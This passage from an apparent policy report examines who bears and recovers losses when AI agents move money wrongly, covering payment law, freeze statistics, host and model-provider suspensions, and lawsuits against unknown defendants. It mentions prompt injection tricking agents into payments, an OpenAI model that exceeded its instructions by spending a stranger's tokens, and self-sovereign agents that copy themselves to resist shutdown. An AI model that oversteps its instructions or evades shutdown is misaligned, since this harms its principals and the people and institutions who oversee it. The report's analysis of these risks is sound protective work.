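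Irreversible payments suit purchases of a few cents, because a dispute would cost more than the purchase. They also let sellers deal with unknown agents without the risk that a buyer will take the data and then reverse the payment. However, a buyer who receives nothing has to rely on the seller's goodwill for a refund, even when the payment was $10,000. AP2 mandates can accompany stablecoin payments and improve the evidence, but they do not give anyone the power to reverse the payment. For larger purchases, an escrow service could hold the money until the goods arrive, much like the mediator in Ng and Shen's bartering experiment. It would charge a fee and need a way to judge whether the seller had delivered.

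### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose Ana lets her agent spend up to $200 from her bank account on a printer, and it spends $900. Whether she can recover the money may depend on whether the payment was "unauthorised".

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act is the main law for consumer bank accounts and debit cards in the United States. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card or login, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the official commentary on the rules, the exclusion applies even if the person exceeds the consumer's instructions, as when a relative borrows a card and overspends.

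That weakens Ana's case, because she bears the loss if the company that runs the agent counts as a person to whom she gave access. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different statute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Ana arguably made the payment herself. She also has a printer, which may count as a benefit.

Ana would have a better case if a thief had stolen her password from the agent. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person behind it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, and a bank cannot use a consumer's carelessness to increase her liability. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the thief tricks the agent into using the password without ever obtaining it, so the payment comes from software that Ana allowed into her account.

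Banks are trying to use their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, which took effect on 24 November 2026, lets the bank treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the full agreement goes further and treats an agent's transactions as authorised "without further verification". Citibank's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean article *Citibank Customers Liable Even If AI Agent Is Hacked* (Song, 2026). PNC and Citizens have made similar changes.

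Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank cannot use such terms to avoid a refund that the Act clearly requires. The terms have more effect where the Act is unclear, and they matter most to businesses, whose accounts the Act does not protect.

Under the separate law for credit cards, it also matters whether the card's user had apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder made it look as if the user had permission. An agent with a valid network token probably would have apparent authority. Cardholders can separately dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, but that does not help when the merchant sent exactly what the agent ordered. OpenAI's terms preserve card users' existing dispute rights, but Wagman notes that these rights do not clearly establish who should pay for an agent's poor judgment.

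US regulators have not agreed on an answer. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. By December 2026, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect litigation.

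In the European Union and the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove that consent, and a record that someone used the card or app is not always enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Most online payments also require strong customer authentication, which ties the customer's approval to a particular amount and payee. An agent shopping on its own cannot easily obtain that approval, so its provider has to ask the user or rely on an exemption.

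European law also lets a payer claim a refund within eight weeks if they approved a card payment without knowing the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Legislators wrote this rule with hotels and car rentals in mind, but it might cover Ana's $900 printer. It would not cover a holiday booked for the wrong weekend at the expected price.

There is a good case for making the agent's provider pay when the agent exceeds clear instructions, because the provider can correct the fault for every user, whereas the bank may see only the amount and the merchant. A New York enforcement attorney took this position at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the loss most cheaply. This would sometimes be a user who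 gave vague instructions or a merchant whose own agent negotiated worse terms. She cites as a precedent the card industry's rule that whoever had not adopted chip technology bore certain counterfeiting losses. That rule was easy to apply because anyone could see whether a shop had a chip reader, but it is much easier to dispute whether an instruction was clear enough.

### How much money comes back

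In 2025 the FBI's team tried to stop transfers in 3,900 incidents. Thieves had attempted to take $1.164 billion in those incidents, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of it.

| Destination | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Foreign accounts | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |

The FBI calls the 61% for US accounts a recovery rate, but it measures money frozen. Some of that money may never reach the victims, for example because several of them have claims to the same account. IC3 received just over a million complaints that year, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, so the money the team froze came to about 3% of reported losses. Banks recovered some of the rest without the FBI's help, but many victims never report a theft, which would make the frozen share of all losses lower.

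Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the reported losses. According to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*, the FBI's report leaves out cryptocurrency stolen from trading platforms. The FBI's figures do not separate thefts involving AI agents from other thefts.

Tether has frozen much larger sums, totaling more than $4.4 billion worldwide by April 2026, including $2.1 billion in cooperation with US authorities, according to yyctrader in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. The law firm EMM Legal, in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, counts 4,858 addresses and $2.24 billion frozen in one twelve-month period. A few large cases dominate such totals. In April, for example, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses.

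Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, freezes much less than Tether. For 2023 to 2025, the blockchain-analysis company AMLBot counted 7,268 addresses that Tether had frozen, holding about $3.3 billion, and 372 that Circle had frozen, holding about $109 million. Tether had only about two to four times as many tokens in circulation. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from policy, since Tether often freezes addresses when police ask, while Circle generally waits until it is legally required to.

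None of these totals gives a recovery rate, because nobody knows how many stolen tokens escaped freezing. They also include money frozen under sanctions and in investigations of crimes other than theft. EMM Legal reports that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, but that figure does not show how much Tether reissued to victims.

These totals understate the importance of speed, because holders can move money before it is frozen. Tether needs several approvals to freeze an address, and for a long time the first was visible on the blockchain before the freeze took effect. AMLBot estimated in 2025 that holders had used such gaps to move about $78 million since 2017. One gap lasted 44 minutes. The estimate excludes any money moved in the time that victims, investigators and police took before Tether began the freeze process.

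Freezes also make it less important to find the thief. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a debt of 300, taking was profitable when the chance of being caught was below one third. Suppose payment firms freeze and return 61 of the 100, as in the FBI's domestic cases. The principal then keeps 39 and owes 239 if caught, so taking is profitable only when the chance is below 39/239, or about one in six.

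### A theft of $10,000 in each system

Suppose a prompt injection tricks an American consumer's agent into sending a thief $10,000, and the owner notices an hour later.

If the agent paid by credit card, the thief needed a merchant account, and the merchant's bank may still be holding the money. If the card issuer accepts that the payment was unauthorised, the owner gets back at least $9,950, though a final decision may take up to 90 days. If the issuer decides that the owner authorised whatever the agent did, the owner may get nothing. The result depends more on this unsettled legal question than on the ability to reverse the payment, and nobody has published figures on how often issuers accept such claims.

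If the agent used a bank transfer within the United States, the FBI's average of 61% would mean that about $6,100 was frozen and $3,900 lost. This is probably optimistic, because the average domestic case in the FBI's figures involved $233,000 and a smaller theft may get less attention. The FBI's criteria for international cases have included a minimum of $50,000, which would exclude a theft of this size. Thieves can also divide the money. The FBI reports that a thief who takes over a victim's account can make 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different banks, which in this example would average $200 or less. The team can request freezes after a thief has passed the money to another account (a "second hop"), but each additional account requires another request.

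In the UK, the owner might recover almost all of an equivalent sum within a week. But the reimbursement rule covers consumers who have been deceived, and it is unclear whether deceiving a consumer's agent counts.

If the agent paid in stablecoins, the owner would probably recover either everything or nothing. The issuer can freeze the full $10,000 if the tokens are still at an address it can block. But the owner has already lost an hour and still has to persuade the police or a court to make a request. If the last stage then takes 44 minutes, the thief has had at least 1 hour and 44 minutes to move the tokens, which a program can do in seconds. The recovery rate would match the 61% for bank transfers only if the tokens were still in place in about six cases out of ten.

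### Assets that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company can freeze them at an address. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Investigators could follow the ether on the public blockchain, but they could stop it only when it reached a company willing to freeze it or when the thieves converted it into an asset with an issuer.

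Thieves can also make the opposite conversion before a freeze. Many decentralised exchanges, programs that trade tokens without a company approving each trade, keep their tokens in a common pool. If a thief swaps stolen USDC for ether there, the USDC joins tokens that belong to other people. If the issuer then froze the pool, it would mainly hurt those people, and the thief would keep the ether. Some stablecoins, including DAI, cannot be frozen. A thief who plans ahead can avoid an issuer's freeze fairly easily, so freezes work best against thieves who are careless or slow, or who have more money than they can convert quickly.

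### Wrongful freezes and private power

Only 3.6% of the addresses that Tether has blacklisted have ever come off the list, according to EMM Legal. This may be because almost all the freezes were justified, or because owners find it very hard to challenge them. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million of its tokens, allegedly at the request of Bulgarian police who had not followed the proper international procedure. A shop that unknowingly accepts stolen tokens may also have them frozen after it has delivered the goods.

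Some people use these procedures to take property. A buyer can receive goods, falsely claim the payment was unauthorised and obtain a chargeback. Merchants respond by collecting evidence and fighting claims, which counts as arming in the models. An agent could file many such claims with little effort, so easier refunds would not necessarily make property more secure. Signed mandates should help honest merchants by making it harder for buyers to deny a purchase.

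Payment companies can also have their own interests in what they block. *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US banks have been finding and removing outside agents that act in customers' accounts. Albu writes that JPMorgan Chase warned of thousands of "rogue agents", and that Bank of America wants to establish who is liable for payments that AI authorises. Both concerns are reasonable, but agents could also move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. According to an estimate in a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits. Blocking agents therefore protects a bank from competition as well as protecting its customers from theft, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much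 each motive contributes.

Banks are regulated, and their customers can move their money elsewhere. The owner of a frozen stablecoin has fewer options, because only the issuer can lift the freeze. Rules requiring issuers to explain each freeze, review it within a fixed time and compensate owners for mistakes would limit issuers' power. But if issuers had to pay for wrongful freezes and not for thefts they failed to stop, they would have reason to wait for a court order, as Circle generally does. By then, many thieves would have swapped the tokens.

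## Cutting off computing power and accounts

No issuer can freeze stolen tokens once a thief has swapped them for ether. But the agent that stole them still needs a computer to run on, and most agents also call an AI model over the internet each time they choose an action. The company that rents out the computer (the host) can switch it off, and the company that runs the model can block the agent's requests. An agent with its own wallet still depends on these companies, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that operators can shut down the models and servers an agent relies on.

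Cutting off an agent can prevent it from taking more, but it doesn't return what the agent has already taken. The tokens stay in whatever wallet the agent sent them to, and a principal who has a copy of the key can spend them from another computer.

### What hosts and model companies can do

Suppose an agent on a rented server breaks into a website and empties a customer's wallet. The website's logs show the server's internet address, and public registries show which hosting company owns that address, so the victim can send the host an abuse report. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, passes such reports to its customer and asks for a reply within 24 hours. If the customer doesn't reply, AWS may block the server or suspend the account. Google Cloud's terms likewise give customers 24 hours to correct a violation. Both companies can suspend a customer immediately over a serious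 security risk.

The victim will find it harder to identify the model company, because the traffic between the server and the model is encrypted. The company usually has to detect the abuse itself or hear of it from the police. It can then ban the account and revoke the agent's API keys, the passwords that let software call the model. If the account belongs to a business with 10,000 customers, a ban stops all of their agents. OpenAI lets developers attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests so that it can act against one user instead of the whole account.

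| | Host | Model company |
|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | The server, its storage and its network connection | Further use of the model |
| Records it may hold | Billing details, login addresses and the contents of the disk | Billing details, the agent's instructions and the model's replies |
| How the agent may continue | Move to another host | Call another model, or run programs it has already written |

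These records can help identify the principal, if they still exist. OpenAI normally keeps records of business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, while Anthropic may keep conversations that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years. US investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. A subpoena is enough to obtain the customer's name, address and payment details, but investigators generally need a warrant for the content. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a provider in another member state to hand over data within ten days. The deadline is eight hours in an emergency, but most thefts would not qualify because an emergency must involve a threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure.

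Records are also of little use until somebody searches them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its model Claude could have reached the internet, and described three incidents in July 2026. The scan missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If it had deleted the records after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident this way.

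### How quickly suspensions work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims. A month earlier it had reported banning a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In both cases the bans came after some of the thefts.

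A suspension also costs the taker little if a new account is cheap. Suppose each taking brings in 100 and each replacement account costs 20. The scheme stays profitable unless the provider stops more than four accounts in five before their first theft. If a new account costs 150, the provider can make the scheme unprofitable by keeping the average below one and a half thefts per account. Identity checks can raise the cost of a new account, because the taker then needs a new identity as well as a new email address. OpenAI requires a government ID from organisations that want to use some of its advanced models, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

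### What providers must know about their customers

Most cloud companies ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The card often leads to a real person, but the company may never have checked any of these details.

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the rule would also cover these companies' foreign resellers and require reports on the use of their services for large AI training. The department could exempt some providers and impose conditions on customers from particular countries.

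Two presidential orders underlie the proposal. The first, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, calls for the identity checks. The payment details it lists for collection include cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which could help investigators connect a server to a theft. The second, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, was the basis for the training reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted. The entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the proposal.

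Since 2022, India has required cloud, server and VPN companies to record customers' verified names, addresses and reasons for using the service, and to keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. (A VPN hides a user's internet address.) ExpressVPN and NordVPN removed their servers from India rather than comply. China requires users of many network services to give their real names. The European Union requires companies that register domain names to verify contact details, but has no general equivalent for cloud hosting.

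*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud companies as enforcers. It proposes four roles for them: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying who customers are and what they are doing, and restricting access for those who break the rules. Governments already give banks and airlines similar duties. Cloud companies are few, and they already collect much of the information they would need, because they use it for billing. From this they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work uses. They can't check finer details, such as what data went into training, without seeing the customer's code and data.

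The proposal is designed for the most advanced AI systems, so Heim and colleagues want to concentrate on customers whose computing work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This would spare small businesses and individuals. But an agent can empty wallets from a server that costs a few dollars a month, and its computing use would look the same as an honest shop's. Record keeping is the part of the proposal that is useful for protecting property, because it can link a server to a person after a theft. It would work only if it covered small customers, which would raise the privacy problems that Heim and colleagues try to avoid. They add that other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or AI work could move to places with weaker oversight.

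### Stolen, resold and private computers

Identity checks lead to the wrong person when a thief uses somebody else's account. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described criminals using stolen cloud passwords to run AI models, a practice it named LLMjacking, and estimated that this could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day. Suspending the account stops the thief but also interrupts the victim's business.

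Resale has a similar effect. A large host that rents servers to a reseller may know only the reseller, who may accept cryptocurrency and not ask for a name. The host can still switch off the server, but it can't identify who was using it.

Some hosts make a business of ignoring complaints. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that it accused of serving ransomware gangs. In November the Treasury also sanctioned a British company, saying that Aeza had moved its internet addresses there. Such hosts still buy connections from ordinary network companies, which can disconnect them, though this may also cut off innocent customers.

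Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) observe in *Trustless Autonomy* that when an agent depends on a company's model, the company can halt it instantly by banning its account. An agent that runs an open-weight model doesn't need a model company, and if it runs on a computer in the owner's home, it doesn't need a hosting company either. But the internet provider usually knows who pays for the connection, and police who identify the owner can seize the computer. Private hardware therefore protects a thief mainly when nobody can trace the connection.

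Cutting off computing power may not stop an agent that spreads to other people's devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to do this. No single company could shut such a program down, though it might spread slowly. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps, so their conclusion about real devices is a forecast.

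### Agents that no single party can stop

Some developers deliberately give up control of their agents. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) ask who can decisively intervene when an agent has to be stopped. The host can stop an agent that runs on an ordinary cloud server. It is less clear who can stop one that runs on a network of computers with many independent owners and keeps its wallet key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter.

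The owner of the computer can still turn it off, but the agent may be able to restart elsewhere. If the only copy of the key to stolen tokens is inside the sealed hardware, turning off the computer for good would put the tokens out of the victim's reach. To get them back, an enforcer would need the agent to keep running and to cooperate.

Hu and Rong discuss three deployed systems.

| System | What the agents control | Who or what can still constrain them |
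|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A social media account and cryptocurrency | The social network X can suspend the account |
| Freysa | A prize fund that people try to talk it into releasing | Nobody can overrule its decisions about the fund, except by persuading it |
| Spore.fun | Wallets, their own tokens and the creation of new agents | X, token buyers and suppliers of computing power |

Spore.fun is the closest of the three to an agent that nobody can stop. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes what happened after its launch in December 2024. Each agent issued a token and paid for its computing power from the proceeds. An agent could create new agents if its token reached a total value of $500,000, and was programmed to destroy itself if the token didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations,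 but by May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Running out of money ended these agents without any action by a court or host. Traders called snipers watched for new tokens and bought the first supply within moments of launch, which ruined some of the young agents. The developers responded by launching several tokens at once, and later by abandoning launches that attracted suspicious buyers. Sniping isn't taking in this report's sense, since the snipers paid for the tokens, but defending against it used up resources, as arming does. An agent beyond an enforcer's reach may also have no enforcer to protect it when others prey on it.

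Spore.fun also depends on people more than its reputation suggests. The team behind Phala, the network that supplies its computing power, developed Spore.fun and rewrote the launch procedure between generations. According to Hu and Rong, the developers cannot switch off a running agent or read its keys. The developers could still influence which agents came next.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages on the way to full independence. An agent first uses tools at a sponsor's expense, then earns enough to pay its own costs, then copies itself to new hosts, and finally adapts its methods when platforms try to stop it. According to the paper, no agent has yet reached the last stage. Even the second is demanding. The paper mentions an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Running a model that costs about a dollar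 an hour, another of the paper's examples, would take $168 of that and leave about $32 for everything else.

At the second stage, an agent stops when its host suspends it, even if it has plenty of money. At the third, it survives only if it copies itself faster than hosts remove the copies. If each copy makes another every ten days on average and hosts remove each copy after five days, the group dies out. If removal takes 20 days, the group grows even though every host is enforcing its rules.

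Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents less common but cannot prevent them altogether. This is probably right, but the security share depends mostly on how common they are. If hosts can stop 99 out of 100 thieving agents, owners are much safer than under anarchy, unless the remaining agent copies itself or does most of the stealing. The newsletter Hyperdimensional also distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones, because an agent could pay its own bills by selling honest services. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's tokens was rogue but not self-sovereign, since it went beyond its instructions while running as the company's own internal model.

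### Agents whose principals have died

An agent can also lose its principal by accident. If it runs on an ordinary cloud server, it will usually be shut down eventually, when the payment card stops working and the host closes the account. Until then, the principal's executor can ask the host to shut it down.

An agent that pays its costs from its own cryptocurrency wallet could continue for much longer. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call such agents feral, like domestic animals that have returned to the wild. They write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die but only go bankrupt, and that anybody who adds money to its wallet can revive it. With nobody to correct the agent, its behaviour may drift towards whatever earns enough to keep it running.

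Their work is openly speculative and presents a fictional technical standard dated February 2035, under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. If the owner dies and the heir doesn't claim the agent, a community vote appoints somebody else. Hu and Fangting then describe how their own proposal could fail. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and inherit that person's agents. More checks on deaths and identities would make a convincing false identity more valuable, and eventually an agent would hire people to pose as its owner and in effect inherit itself. Human thieves already use front companies in much the same way. The only deployed agents that Hu and Fangting describe in detail are those of Spore.fun, whose developers are alive and known.

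*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) presents a scenario in which people arrange this deliberately, by signing a will that creates an independent agent after their death. It is also a design experiment, in which visitors to a website draft instructions and watch a rehearsal.

Hu and Fangting expect control over feral agents to move to the services around them. Even if nobody could switch the agents off, websites could refuse to list their tokens and stablecoin issuers could freeze their funds. That might stop an agent that has to buy computing power every day, because it would run out of usable money.

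### Errors and abuse by platforms

A host that can cut off a thief can also cut off users who have stolen nothing, and it may have commercial reasons to do so. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned an assistant that competed with Amazon's control over how customers shop. Model companies also supply businesses that compete with them. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf, which hadn't stolen anything, said it got less than five days' notice. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A supplier may choose its customers, within the limits of competition law, but a business whose agents rely on one supplier can lose them all in a week.

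Errors can be just as damaging. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because Google staff had left a setting blank. Members could not use their online accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it had kept backups with another company. Such backups count as arming in the models, even though the danger came from a host that was supposed to keep the data safe.

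A host could also seize property. A dishonest employee with server access may be able to copy an agent's wallet key unless it is kept in sealed hardware. The same hardware that shields thieves from enforcers therefore also protects honest owners from their hosts. A more ordinary risk is that a company bans a customer and keeps the prepaid balance, which may be small for one person but substantial for a business that runs thousands of agents.

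The customer's remedies depend mostly on the contract.

| | Cloud or model company | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often 24 hours, or none in an emergency | Usually before the hearing, except for urgent orders |
| Who decides | The company, sometimes using software | A judge with no stake in the dispute |
| Reasons | Often brief | Usually given, and often public |
| Appeal | To the same company | To a higher court |
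| Compensation for a mistake | Limited by the contract | Sometimes available from the party who asked for the order |

AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Someone whose trading agent runs on a $20-a-month server could therefore recover at most $240, even if a wrongful suspension cost them $50,000.

A lawsuit may not restore a suspended account in time. On 9 January 2021, AWS told Parler, a social network, that it would suspend Parler's account the next day for failing to remove violent posts. Parler sued, and on 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but the judge noted that AWS could suspend a customer immediately. Parler stayed offline until it found another host in February.

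A platform also doesn't have to accept the authorities' conclusions. In 2021 Google closed the account of a father in San Francisco because its software had classified a picture of his son as child abuse. He had taken the picture to show a doctor the boy's infection. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes suspensions by companies somewhat more like court decisions. Hosts, including cloud companies, must give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms on content. Larger online platforms must also accept complaints for six months and may not leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. But the complaint rules cover only services that publish users' content, so an ordinary cloud host would have to give reasons but not offer an appeal. It is also unclear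 whether an agent's theft counts as content.

For theft, a better rule than longer notice would let a host pause an agent at once but require the host to preserve the data, keys and prepaid balance until a person had reviewed the case. A thief could use a longer notice period to move the agent and the money. With an immediate pause, the owner of a wrongly suspected agent would lose some working time but keep the property.

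## Court orders against unknown and foreign defendants

A platform can reject a victim's complaint, but it risks fines and the seizure of its assets if it disobeys a court order. If the victim can start a lawsuit, a court order can be useful even when nobody knows the thief's name, because it can bind the exchange that holds the stolen tokens or the host that keeps the records.

### Suing someone without a name

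English courts allow claims against "persons unknown", and American courts against "John Doe". The claimant describes the defendants by what they did. An agent can't be a defendant, so if one emptied a wallet, the claim would be against whoever controlled the agent at the time and whoever now controls the address that received the tokens. The claimant usually files the claim first, then seeks an urgent order to stop the property from being moved, then seeks an order for information, and finally serves (formally notifies) the defendants.

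An insurer brought *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), which a High Court judge decided in private in December 2019. After hackers locked a customer's computers, the insurer paid a ransom of 109.25 bitcoins, then worth $950,000. It traced 96 of the coins to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. The insurer sued the hackers and the current holder of the coins as persons unknown, along with two companies that ran Bitfinex.

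The judge heard the insurer without telling the defendants, who might otherwise have moved the coins. He granted a proprietary injunction over the 96 bitcoins, which were 88% of the ransom. This type of injunction protects particular assets that the claimant says are theirs. The insurer had also asked for a freezing order, which stops a defendant from disposing of any assets up to a stated value, but the judge postponed that request.

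A claimant who seeks such an order must tell the judge about facts that help the absent defendant, and must normally promise to compensate the defendant for losses if the order turns out to be unjustified. *D'Aloia* (Wyatt and Whitehouse, 2024) describes a case in which a judge lifted an injunction because the claimant had not mentioned a possible defence for the exchange Binance. A mistaken freeze could also cost a claimant a great deal, because in a judgment of 20 November 2026 the Court of Appeal took a broad view of the losses that claimants may have to cover (Andrews, 2026, *Court of Appeal gives judgment on the breadth of the cross-undertaking*).

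English courts have two main orders for getting information from third parties. A Norwich Pharmacal order makes someone who has become mixed up in a wrong, usually innocently, reveal who committed it. A Bankers Trust order makes a bank or exchange reveal what happened to stolen property. The judge also put off the insurer's requests for these orders, because earlier judges had disagreed about whether an English court could make them against a company abroad. But he ordered the defendants to provide information about their identities. The idea was that Bitfinex would name the holder of the coins, who would then name the hackers.

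A New York case shows how a claimant can serve papers on someone with no known name or address. The New York Supreme Court's *LCX AG v 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022) recounts that LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein, lost tokens worth about $7.9 million on 8 January 2022. The thieves used Tornado Cash, a program that pools users' tokens to hide where they came from, and on 9 May they swapped some of the proceeds into the stablecoin USDC. The Block's *You've been airdropped* explains that LCX sued in New York because Centre, which then operated USDC's blacklist, was based there. The judge blocked the account on 3 June, 146 days after the theft but only 25 days after the swap into USDC, which Centre could freeze.

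LCX's lawyers then sent the wallet a token containing a link to the court papers. By 15 June, 256 people had clicked the link, and on that day two lawyers appeared for the anonymous defendants. The judge ruled in August that sending the token was valid service. She also ordered the defendants' law firm to name its client within 48 hours, because lawyer-client confidentiality does not cover a client's identity.

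Service by token assumes that a person looks at the wallet. Scammers also commonly send unexpected tokens with links, and a well-designed agent would ignore such a token as a possible prompt injection. A principal who leaves everything to the agent might not hear of the case until the court has given judgment.

### What the claimants recovered

| Case | Loss | Main orders | Result for the claimant |
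|---|---|---|---|
| AA (2019) | 109.25 bitcoins | Injunction over 96 bitcoins | Coins preserved while the claim continued |
| LCX (2022) | $7.9 million | Block on about $1.3 million in USDC; lawyers to name their client | Part of the loss frozen |
| D'Aloia (2022–2024) | About £2.5 million | Freezing order; disclosure by exchanges | Settlement with Binance; nothing from Bitkub |
| Jones (2022) | 89.6 bitcoins, bought with £480,206 | Freezing order; disclosure by Huobi; judgment for the bitcoins | All 89.6 bitcoins |

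Art and Living's *‘First Time Ever’, US Law Firm Airdrops NFT Subpoena in Exchange Hack* reports that LCX said about 60% of its stolen funds had been frozen. It mentions the USDC and 500 ether that Coinbase's European business froze under an order from Liechtenstein. At January prices, these come to only about 36% of the loss, so the rest of the frozen funds must have been other assets. Freezing the funds also did not by itself return them to LCX.

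Gary Jones got the best result, partly by mistake. He sent his bitcoins to a fake trading website in 2019 and early 2020, and hired lawyers and investigators in May 2020. The High Court's *Gary Jones v Persons Unknown & Ors (No.2)* (2025) sets out what followed. A judge made a freezing order on 28 June 2022 and ordered the exchange Huobi to identify the holder of a wallet. Huobi ignored the request for information and took no part in the case. Jones won summary judgment (judgment without a full trial) on 6 September, and Huobi then paid him 89.6 bitcoins, worth about £1.5 million at the time.

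But Jones's expert had traced his bitcoins wrongly, and none of them had gone to that wallet. After paying Jones, Huobi appears to have taken the same amount from the account of Kyrrex, a smaller exchange that had nothing to do with the fraud. Kyrrex applied to overturn the judgment in November 2024 and lost. The judge held that Huobi's own choice, not the judgment, had directly harmed Kyrrex, and that Kyrrex had waited too long. Huobi's company had meanwhile disappeared from the Seychelles register, leaving Jones with little chance of recovering from anyone else. Reed Smith's *More lessons for crypto exchanges* calls the result counterintuitive, because everyone by then accepted that the tracing was wrong.

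Like a refund from a bank's own funds, this recovery cost the thieves nothing.

Fabrizio D'Aloia also lost stablecoins to a fake brokerage, and in June 2022 a judge let him serve the unknown fraudsters by token. Art and Living's *Landmark crypto judgment* reports that the judge also granted a freezing order and a Bankers Trust order against exchanges. D'Aloia sued several of those exchanges. Binance settled, but OKX contested the claim against it, and a judge struck that claim out after D'Aloia's expert accepted that the wallet he had identified had not received the money.

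The claim against the Thai exchange Bitkub went to a five-day trial in June 2024. CMS's *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* puts the amount claimed at 46,291 USDT, less than 2% of what D'Aloia had lost. The claim failed because he couldn't prove that any of his tokens had reached the Bitkub account.

Tracing the tokens was difficult because the fraudsters had mixed tokens from many people. Suppose a wallet receives 100 tokens from Ana and then 100 from Ben, and 100 later leave for an exchange. Ana can claim all 100 if the court assumes that the first tokens in are the first out, but only 50 if it divides them proportionally. D'Aloia's expert said he was using the first-in, first-out method but had adjusted it based on his experience of organised crime. His two reports, which relied on different software, gave very different amounts. Wyatt and Whitehouse note that such evidence often goes unexamined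 because anonymous thieves rarely come to court to challenge it.

D'Aloia would probably have failed even with better tracing. The tokens had already left Bitkub, and his lawyers had not argued that Bitkub was personally liable for receiving them. Exchanges also have a defence, because an innocent buyer can sometimes keep stolen tokens. Many exchanges put deposits into a common wallet and credit the customer's account, and Binance has argued that this amounts to buying the tokens. Bitkub couldn't use this defence because it knew of suspicious activity on the account.

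### The smallest loss worth suing over

A claim pays for itself, on average, only if

P · f · L > C

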